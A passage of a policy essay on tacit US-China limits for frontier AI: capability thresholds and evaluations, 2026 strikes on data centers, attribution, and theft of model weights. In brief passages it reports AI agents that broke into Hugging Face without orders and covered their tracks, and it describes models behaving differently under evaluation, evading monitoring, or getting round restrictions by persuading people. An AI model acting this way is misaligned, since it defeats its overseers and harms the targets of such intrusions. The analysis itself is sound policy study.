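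Karnofsky's remedy was a "limit eval," the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For a weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a real catastrophe, but no remaining practical test could settle the question. He argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model had the dangerous ability, and act accordingly.

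In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it.

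Anthropic then questioned the five who had said yes. It concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported a final count of zero out of 16. Because the follow-up covered only those five, it could only lower the count. Anthropic expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. If colleagues who use the same model every day can interpret one threshold differently, two rival governments are unlikely to reach the same interpretation by watching each other.

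OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, shows how a company applies a capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical," the top level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, named Astra the company's first model at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began a limited release, keeping the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

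This was a reasonable way to use a threshold meant to trigger protections, since a company can add protections before it is certain they are necessary. A foreign government would have found the episode harder to interpret, because the August statement was about uncertainty, the September one was about a classification, and both came from the company that built the model. If Critical had been the limit between two states, it would have been unclear exactly when OpenAI crossed it. Reaching the level also led to restrictions but did not stop the release.

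Competition can also undo a threshold that everybody understands. Anthropic's framework once included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate protections in place. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. According to reports by Semafor and Transformer at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company abandoned the pledge because stopping alone might let someone else go ahead, not because the threshold was unclear. A government that thought its survival was at stake would feel the same pressure more strongly.

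### Measured progress

A limit stated as a test score would at least avoid vague words like "significantly." One candidate is the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organization METR. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not regard the figures as robust. A month earlier it had warned that its current set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and only the lowest figure is below that threshold. If the limit were 40 hours, or one working week, the model would be under it by the lowest figure and over it by the other two.

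The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both put the doubling time for horizons at about four months. At that rate, the lowest and highest figures, 11.3 and 270 hours, are about 4.6 doublings apart, or some 18 months of progress. Even 11.3 and 71 hours are more than ten months apart. The uncertainty about a single model could therefore exceed the seven-month American lead that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes.

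Better tasks should reduce this uncertainty, and METR's measurements of weaker models vary much less. But the uncertainty is worst at the frontier, where a limit would matter most, because models there can usually do nearly everything in the tests. A limit well below the frontier would be easier to measure, but the leading country would already be over it.

Testers also have to choose a harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information it receives. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. OpenAI said the model had saturated the test, while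 the foundation used the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

Both scores can be right because they measure different things. A common harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies. The higher score is more useful to a government worried about what a rival could do, since the rival would surely use its best harness. A limit of 80 percent would therefore have to specify the harness, but a state could then stay under the limit on the official test while using a better harness in private.

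Unlike a missile being counted by inspectors, a model may also behave differently during a test. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Participants warned that if a system can behave one way under evaluation while pursuing other goals, current monitoring may miss a violation even when the developer has accepted the limit.

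### Round numbers, laws and evaluators

Some of these problems are less serious than they look. Round numbers can be focal points, like the flat 1 percent in Schelling's example of relief contributions. Many people who work on AI policy might guess 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP if they had to guess a compute limit, but nobody would guess 3.7 × 10^25. Putting a number in law makes it more familiar, because companies and regulators organize their work around it. The law might also offer a ready-made rule even to states it does not bind, as the Geneva Protocol did for poison gas.

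The best-known laws use two different compute thresholds, and neither is firmly established between the United States and China. An American executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China regulates on another basis, so thresholds familiar in Brussels or Sacramento may mean very little to officials in Beijing. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that the key question for Chinese rules is whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China.

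A better defense of capability thresholds is that they need no tacit agreement. A company or government can adopt a threshold for its own models and appoint people to monitor it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Zhao describes the plan, an independent evaluator would have the same access as an employee while a model was in training, and checkpoints would take effect when the model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

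An evaluator inside a laboratory can repeat a test, examine the training process and ask what an ambiguous result means. The definition of a threshold can run to many pages, and its writers can revise it. This resolves most of the difficulties described so far, but it gives up on a limit that rivals could observe silently from a distance, and an American evaluator would reassure China only if China trusted that evaluator.

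China has no equivalent whose findings it could offer in return. Zhao points out that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists several of the same dangers, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to continuing access. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules do not put an independent evaluator inside a laboratory throughout development.

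If American companies published their tripwires, these might in time become the only detailed proposal available, much as the letter R did in Schelling's game. But the player offered R had to match it to win anything, whereas China could ignore an American tripwire and keep training, and might gain from doing so.

Other governments would prefer an international body. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* describes a declaration, launched alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2026, in which an initial 22 political leaders asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Such a body could supply shared definitions and inspections, but it would depend on the United States and China, and neither signed the declaration.

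### What published red lines restrict

Scientists and campaigners have drawn up their own lists of limits. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing with five red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 and gave eight examples. The table sorts all thirteen limits by what they restrict.

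| What the line restricts | IDAIS Beijing statement | Examples from the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| An act by a state | None | Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons; using weapons that kill without meaningful human control |
| Another use of AI | None | Social scoring and mass surveillance; passing off an AI as a person |
| The behavior of a system | Taking actions to unduly increase its power | None |
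| A level of capability | Being able to copy or improve itself without human approval; substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction; being able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks alone; being able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently | Releasing agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure; deploying systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction; building systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without authorization; building systems that people cannot shut down at once |

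Eight of the thirteen red lines depend on a level of capability. Only two restrict what one state might do to another, and both concern weapons. Neither list includes attacks on data centers or the theft of model weights. This is not a fault, because the lists were meant to prevent disasters caused by AI, not to keep the peace between two governments. But it makes international support for "red lines" poor evidence that rivals have begun to settle on limits for their own conduct.

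The sorting involves some judgment. Releasing, deploying and building are acts by developers, so the last four examples from the Global Call are partly about acts. They are in the bottom row because a developer has to know what a system can do before it knows whether the rule applies. The sorting also depends on wording. A rule that no AI system should copy itself without permission would restrict behavior, and a copy found on an outside computer would be evidence of a violation. The IDAIS statement says that no system should be *able* to do so, and only testing can establish whether a system is able.

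Experts at the London meeting discussed ways to replace limits on capability levels with limits on a developer's choices. They considered banning systems that update their own weights in real time, denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them, and keeping such models away from large financial and cloud-computing services. A developer can follow these rules without judging how capable its model is. An inspector could check compliance, but a foreign government without inspectors would still see very little.

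The participants acknowledged that a capable model might get around a restriction by finding a flaw in its host computers or persuading a person to act for it. They thought any line drawn across the continuous process of AI improving AI would be arbitrary and contentious. They also expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions, and national security is where a limit between rivals would matter most.

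### How Beijing reads a capability limit

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 for their first formal talks on the dangers of AI, the Americans wanted to discuss systems that might escape control. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated this risk as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later told the newspaper that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for restrictions "on a capability as being a trap."

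The two governments nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The contrast fits the claim that acts are easier to limit than capability levels, though it is only one case, and Sullivan was describing the motives of people he had negotiated against. American officials are similarly suspicious of China. Daniel Remler, who joined the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in advanced AI as it claims. The *Los Angeles Times* adds that Beijing has often presented itself as the weaker party in negotiations with Washington and won concessions that way. Each government can therefore suspect that the other's preferred limit is meant to gain an advantage.

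The reaction to Amodei's essay followed this pattern. The essay proposed a slower pace along with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, called the idea a "self-serving bid for profit." Washington rejected it too. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the research firm Trivium, thinks China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

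Chinese leaders have become more willing to discuss those risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to China's political regime. In November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Chinese leaders do not seem to have moved from worrying about these risks to supporting a limit on AI capabilities.

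Liu Chong has made the most direct Chinese argument against a fixed threshold. He argues that AI is developing too quickly for anyone to draw a lasting line between safe and unsafe, and proposes that the United States and China track how the risks change and match their response to the level of risk. Liu heads a center for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research body linked to the Ministry of State Security. He published his proposal on September 28, 2026, days after Trump and Xi had agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese account based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, summarizes it.

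He says officials, companies and researchers in both countries need common terms for that. They would have to agree on what counts as dangerous autonomy, when a model's behavior amounts to a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its model parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy. The Korean journalist 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, reads the proposal as an attempt to keep risk management going even if the technological contest gets worse.

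Liu is open to capability thresholds, since he wants the two countries to discuss a rule about when to stop training, but he objects to a single threshold that stays fixed while the technology changes. The compute table supports a similar conclusion. However, a tacit limit works because it stays fixed. Rivals can observe it without talking if each expects it to be in the same place next year, but they would have to keep discussing a limit that moves.

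Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, is more open to fixed lines. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, she writes that healthy competition has three boundaries. The first is that neither side should cut the other's supply chains. The second is that military uses of AI must be limited, with working channels for a crisis. The third is a multilateral framework, which could cap the intensity of the rivalry or draw red lines. The first two mainly concern conduct. The third might allow a limit on capability, but she does not say what that limit would measure.

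The official talks have so far avoided ceilings on capability. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* reports a speech on November 10, 2026, in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would exchange good practice on testing models before release, and hoped they would warn each other of serious incidents. He made no commitment to limit development. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen later that month, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails," but China's short record of the meeting gave little further detail.

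Even an exchange of warnings between the US and China needs a threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Officials could apply that rule without agreeing on how capable the agent was.

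## Attacks on data centers

Data centers stay in one place, and satellite photographs would show if one had been destroyed. Bombing a data center resembles bombing across the Yalu River in the Korean War, because both sides would recognize it at once. But a state can attack a data center in many ways short of bombing it, and data centers differ in location, ownership and what they run. "No attacks on data centers" could therefore mean one limit or several.

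### Which attacks a rival would recognize

Short of destroying a data center, a government could spy on it, slow its computers, disable its power or cooling, or corrupt its computers' work so that a model turns out worse than its developers expected. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on open threats of sabotage, but these milder forms work best if the victim never notices them.

A developer whose training run keeps failing will probably suspect its own software first. A cyberattack that overheats equipment can cause the same fire as a faulty part, so the usual distinction between physical and cyber attacks doesn't quite separate the attacks that could be mistaken for accidents from those that couldn't. The clearest division is between attacks with weapons, such as drones and missiles, and all other attacks.

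A rival can also see where a data center stands. A limit that protected only sites on each side's own soil would be clear because it followed a national border, as the limit at the Yalu did. Sites abroad are harder to classify. Amazon's data centers in the Gulf belong to an American company, stand on Emirati or Bahraini soil and serve local banks. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, cites the public policy professor Andrew Reddie, who says that in Iran's eyes an Amazon site might as well have an American flag painted on it. Chinese companies such as Alibaba have a smaller but growing presence in the region.

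The United States and Iran spent much of 2026 somewhere between war and peace. They reached a ceasefire in June, but it soon collapsed. American forces have since occasionally struck Iranian targets in operations that the US government calls limited or defensive, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

The most important distinction for the rivalry over AI is between sites that train advanced models and those that provide ordinary cloud services, but it is also the hardest to see. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, points out that cloud companies do not publish customer lists and can move work between sites. An attacker therefore cannot reliably tell whether a building is used for military work, and it should be no easier to tell whether it is used to train a model.

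A foreign government could safely assume that a data center as big as the complex the UAE has planned in Abu Dhabi was for AI. That complex would need 5 gigawatts of power, about 80 times as much as the largest data center in Russia. But smaller data centers might be for AI too, so a government couldn't rule them out by their size.

The law of war does not set a simpler limit. Kubo Mačák, an expert on that law, explains in mitk.am's Armenian report *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026) that a data center counts as a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Storing military intelligence or running military AI might be enough. Both conditions depend on what happens inside the building, so each side can reach its own answer.

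The one remaining limit that Washington and Beijing could both recognize without discussing it is that neither launches an armed attack on a data center in the other's own territory in peacetime. This limit is clear largely because the two governments already avoid bombing each other's territory in peacetime, whatever stands on it. A limit that gave data centers any extra protection would have to cover secret sabotage, sites abroad or attacks in wartime, which is when Schelling's limits on gas and on bombing across the Yalu held.

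### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* reproduces Amazon's March 2 statement confirming that drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites.

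In the RUSI commentary, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia judge it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites deliberately, since its drones were accurate enough to hit such large buildings. They call the strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. They doubt that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. They think the strikes served mostly as a message to anyone who supported the American military, but also frightened investors and disrupted daily life in the Gulf.

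In the same few days, the United States and Israel attacked data centers in Tehran with links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a Bloomberg report cited in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*. CNN later described an American strike on one Iranian data center as a response to Iran's attacks. The public reports do not establish which side struck first. The order matters for a tacit limit on such attacks, because the side that struck second can claim to be punishing the other for violating it.

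The Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to hit, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In April AWS lost a second group of data centers in Bahrain, which took its whole Bahrain region offline.

On July 21, after fighting had resumed, the Guards announced that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. When TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared the next day, neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed the strike. AWS's public status page did not show whether the strike had happened, because it had listed the region as unavailable for months. In August, CNN treated the attack as real and cited satellite images of extensive damage. But the site had already been damaged in the spring, so images of damage alone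 do not prove a new strike.

Iran said it carried out the July attack to retaliate for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, and because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. The two reasons imply different rules. If the attack was a reprisal, Iran might spare data centers as long as the United States spared its nuclear plants. If the reason was Amazon's military work, the site would remain a target for as long as the war lasted.

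On September 15, Amazon said that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones (clusters of one or more data centers) in the UAE. *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in the Times of Israel, adds that most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the region went down in April. A Wall Street Journal report from about the same time, carried by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, counted more than 130 services still disrupted at Amazon's Abu Dhabi facility and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored at each.

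The strikes hit ordinary cloud sites but also affected plans for AI. The UAE is considering dispersing its planned AI complex or putting parts of it underground. OpenAI, which was supposed to be the first tenant, had not signed a lease by September. AI sites would also be harder to replace than the buildings Iran hit, since each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion.

A second exchange, between Russia and Ukraine, began that month. A Russian attack on September 23 destroyed a data center in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that only about one customer in 20 lost service, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Russia's defense ministry said the Ukrainian data centers it attacked processed and transmitted military intelligence,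 according to Mehr News' *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*.

In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. One was the 63-megawatt site at Kaluga, the country's largest data center according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The strikes interrupted payments, deliveries and taxi services across Russia. About a week later, drones attacked a data center that Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, was building in the Saratov region. Ukraine had wanted to show Russia that "two can play this game," according to an unnamed senior official familiar with the operation.

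Schelling credited the prospect of retaliation with preventing gas attacks, and Ukraine was trying to create a similar prospect. But Russia had already attacked, and it isn't clear that Ukraine's strikes changed what Russia did next.

### How much of the limit is left

One reading of this record is that no limit on attacking data centers survives, at least in war. Iran, the United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine were all reported to have attacked them between March and October. Iran and Russia justified their strikes by saying the sites did military work, and Ukraine aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. The same reasoning would cover most of the American cloud industry. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all take part in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud program, so in a war with the United States, China could justify strikes on their data centers in much the same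 words Iran used about Amazon.

There may not have been much of a limit on attacking data centers before 2026. CNN describes physical attacks on them as new that year, but states rarely had a strong reason to bomb data centers before AI and cloud computing made them so valuable. The earlier lack of attacks is therefore far weaker evidence of restraint than the wartime limit on gas, which armies kept even though they had gas ready.

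The other reading is that these were wartime strikes, mostly by countries outside the contest for the most capable AI. Connor Martin makes part of this case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. He expects Ukraine's strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because one Russian estimate puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. He thinks the strikes will still set Russia back, because the Yandex sites held three supercomputers built with American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. None of the reported strikes hit American or Chinese soil, and China took part in none of them.

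This narrower reading is right about peacetime but too optimistic about war. The United States, one of the two main rivals, has reportedly bombed data centers itself, and Chinese planners have surely noticed. The fact that these were wartime strikes is not very reassuring, because a limit that lapses when a war begins offers no protection when the temptation to attack is greatest.

In a war, the United States and China might still attack each other's data centers in third countries but spare those on home territory. Each side in the Korean War showed similar restraint, sparing important targets outside the peninsula despite intense fighting inside it. Nothing that happened in 2026 tests this directly. Ukraine destroyed data centers inside Russia, a nuclear-armed state, which makes home territory look less secure. But Russia was already attacking targets throughout Ukraine, so Ukraine had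 little Russian restraint to preserve.

No government seems to have declared data centers off limits. Imran Khalid argues in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that Washington and Beijing have never tried the easier option of agreeing which kinds of civilian infrastructure to leave alone.

Iran has the clearest official position and rejects any such protection. Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure* quotes Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the country's Supreme National Security Council, as saying in October that no arrangement could leave the economic infrastructure behind attacks on Iran "untouched and immune." An adviser to Iran's chief negotiator went further and described the country's strategy for another war as "no red lines."

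Rezaei has also made a more conditional threat. He told Iranian television in October that Iran had not yet put American technology assets in the UAE and around the Strait of Hormuz on its target list, but would destroy many data centers and AI facilities if war broke out, according to Okezone's *Peringatkan AS, Iran Akan Hancurkan Pusat Data dan Fasilitas AI Jika Diserang* (2026). His claim that these assets were not yet targets is hard to reconcile with the strikes in March and the Guards' published list. i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reports that he repeated the threat to CNN in late November, this time about data centers that American companies are building in the region.

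Both threats depend on the United States resuming the war. Rezaei offers restraint in exchange for restraint and expects Washington to understand the condition without a treaty. This is some evidence that the distinction between war and peace works as a tacit limit even between bitter enemies. The bargain is also about the whole war, with data centers threatened to deter the United States from resuming it.

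### Attribution

For a tacit limit to work, the injured side must be able to see a violation and know who was responsible, or it cannot punish the violator. Even the drone strikes in March took time to sort out. Amazon first said that "objects" had hit a data center and started a fire. It named drones nearly 36 hours after first reporting disruption, according to The Stack, and still did not say whose they were, as NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* noted. Nobody was seriously misled, because Iran was openly firing at the Gulf states. A single unexplained fire in peacetime would be much harder to interpret.

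Serious accidents at data centers make sabotage harder to identify. A 2021 fire at one of Europe's largest data centers, in Strasbourg, took down more than 3.6 million websites, according to DW. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 percent of serious data center failures are sabotage, and that investigators report sabotage in 80 percent of those cases but also in 10 percent of accidents. Out of 1,000 failures, 50 would be sabotage and 950 would be accidents. Investigators would report sabotage in 40 of the first group and 95 of the second, so only 40 of their 135 reports, or about 30 percent, would be correct.

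The investigators in this example are fairly good at their job, but most of their reports of sabotage are wrong. Accidents are so much more common than sabotage that even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. Small changes to the assumptions greatly affect this result.

| Change to the example | Chance that a report of sabotage is right |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accidents double while sabotage stays the same | 17% |
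| Sabotage causes 20% of failures | 67% |
| Investigators mistake only 2% of accidents for sabotage | 68% |
| Two independent investigations both report sabotage | 77% |

The second row may be the most realistic. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports that accidents a government might mistake for an attack have doubled. The third row might describe a crisis, when sabotage is more likely. But investigators under pressure may also suspect it more readily. If they mistook 30 percent instead of 10 percent of accidents for sabotage, the figure in that row would fall from 67 to 40 percent. The last row assumes that the two investigations make separate mistakes. They may not if both rely on the same damaged equipment and logs.

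A government does not need to be certain who sabotaged it before it responds. But if it is 30 percent confident that a rival is responsible, retaliation makes sense only if leaving real sabotage unanswered would be nearly two and a half times as bad as punishing an innocent rival. That will seldom be true between nuclear powers. A careful government would usually wait, and a rival who understood this could carry out much quiet sabotage unpunished.

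Investigators must then name a culprit. If they identified the right one in 70 percent of real cases, an accusation in the original example would be correct only about 21 percent of the time. Blame for recent cyberattacks on other targets has been disputed or tentative. In November France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of disabling refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets in October, which Iran denied. In July American intelligence agencies made a preliminary finding that Iran was probably behind an attack on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Some attackers may have no foreign sponsor. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center, and a local opponent might attack the building instead.

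It can also be unclear who within a government ordered an attack. Jarnecki and Sylvia think the strategic consequences are largely the same whether Iran's leaders or a junior commander chose the Amazon sites. That may be true of the damage and its effect on investors. But who made the choice matters more for a tacit limit, because the other side is trying to infer a policy from the attack, and a junior commander's decision may not reflect government policy.

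### Intrusions that nobody ordered

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, might also launch an attack that no one ordered. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without orders from OpenAI or any government. Khalid recounts that nearly 700 agents coordinated the intrusion and then covered their tracks.

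Hugging Face is an American company, so the break-in never became a dispute between states. Had the victim been Chinese, Chinese investigators could have correctly traced the intrusion to an American developer and still misjudged the US government's intentions. A model's nationality is also an unreliable guide to who is behind an attack. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a group with suspected links to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to automate spying on roughly 30 organizations.

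Washington and Beijing plan to report AI incidents to each other through a new channel, which might let one government tell the other that an intrusion was unintended. The other would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government could order an attack on a rival's data center and blame the software. Pakistan's use of irregular fighters against India raises a similar problem, but rogue AI agents may be a more convincing excuse because a real case is now widely known.

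## Theft of model weights

A model's weights are a file, and a state that steals them can run the model only if it gets the whole file. Theft therefore looks like an unusually clear act to limit. Two governments that could never agree on how to measure AI capability could both understand a rule against copying each other's weights.

Rivals would find it hard to tell whether the other side was keeping a rule against stealing model weights. Copying the weights leaves the original in place and working as before. The thief can run its copy in a guarded building, or use it to train a model that looks like the thief's own work, so the victim may never see anything it recognizes.

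The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, and somebody might notice. But a thief with enough access could first store each weight less precisely, which can shrink the file to a quarter of its size with a fairly small loss of quality. The copying would then take about six days. Limiting network traffic also would not stop an employee from copying the weights directly onto a hard drive.

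Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation that lets rivals cooperate. In Myerson's two-round example, a player who attacked in the first round gained 2 and then lost 3 when the other player retaliated. If the victim catches the attacker with probability p, the expected loss is 3p, and attacking is worthwhile whenever p is below two-thirds. If a victim noticed half of all thefts and named the right thief in 70 percent of those cases, p would be only 0.35. The numbers are invented, but a state that copies a file is surely harder to catch than one that wrecks a building.

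### How secure the weights are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, is the best-known study of the problem. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The researchers judged that developers could not yet reach that level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The study is more than two years old, so it indicates the size of the task but not the state of any company's present defenses.

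In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a tighter security standard that included limits on outgoing traffic. The standard aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but Anthropic acknowledged that it did not cover state programs that target the company with novel methods or by recruiting its staff.

Staff may be the hardest part of an AI project to secure. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a state can bribe or blackmail an employee, or find one who sympathizes with it, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They add that constant surveillance may drive researchers away, and that gathering a project into a few well-guarded places to prevent theft makes it easier to destroy in one attack, such as a bombing.

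Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026, told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese agents had infiltrated both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He also said that the companies do little vetting compared with defense contractors. His account of the vetting deserves more weight than his estimate, because he went through the hiring himself, while the article identifies no spy or stolen file.

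By early December 2026, no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. The nearest cases differ from such a theft. In 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, and the file soon spread across the internet. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The secrets concerned Google's chips and the software that runs its supercomputers.

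The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that states are holding back. A skilled thief would leave no sign, and a victim who found one might keep quiet to protect its business or to avoid revealing how it detected the theft. A government that sees no thefts cannot tell whether a rival is holding back or stealing undetected. It therefore has little basis for expecting restraint, and a tacit limit depends on each side expecting restraint from the other.

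### The 2015 understanding

States have also long tolerated being spied on more than being attacked. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken the personal records of more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office, and officials privately blamed China. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, classed the breach as espionage. When senators pressed for a tougher response, he suggested that the United States was open to the same accusation.

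American officials objected much more strongly when China stole from companies. In September 2015, they told reporters that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. On September 25, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. This was a spoken understanding, not a treaty.

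The understanding distinguished acts by their purpose. It did not forbid a Chinese agency from breaking into an American aircraft maker to learn how to shoot down its planes, but it did forbid the agency from passing the same files to a Chinese aircraft maker. The intrusion would look the same to the victim in either case, and the victim might not know which kind of theft it had suffered until a product resembling its own appeared, perhaps years later.

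The evidence of what happened next is mixed. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into at least seven American technology and drug companies in about three weeks, starting the day after the announcement. FireEye, another security company, found in 2016 that successful intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders spoke. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the understanding, and in December American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign against companies.

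Some observers conclude that the understanding worked for a year or two and failed when relations worsened over trade. Others give more credit to Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military, which had run much of the easily detected hacking, and to his campaign against officers who stole for private profit. It may also be that better hackers took over and security companies detected less of their activity. The decline started early, which makes it hard to credit to the announcement. The timing fits American pressure better, since the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking in May 2014.

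Whichever explanation is right, a rule based on purpose would work poorly for model weights. A frontier model is a commercial product that can also write cyberattacks and analyze intelligence. A Chinese agency that stole one could say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted the model for national defense. The more American officials describe AI as decisive for national security, the harder it is for them to argue that stealing it is merely commercial theft. A limit on stealing weights would have to cover theft for any purpose, and neither government has ever accepted such a limit on spying.

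### Where use ends and taking begins

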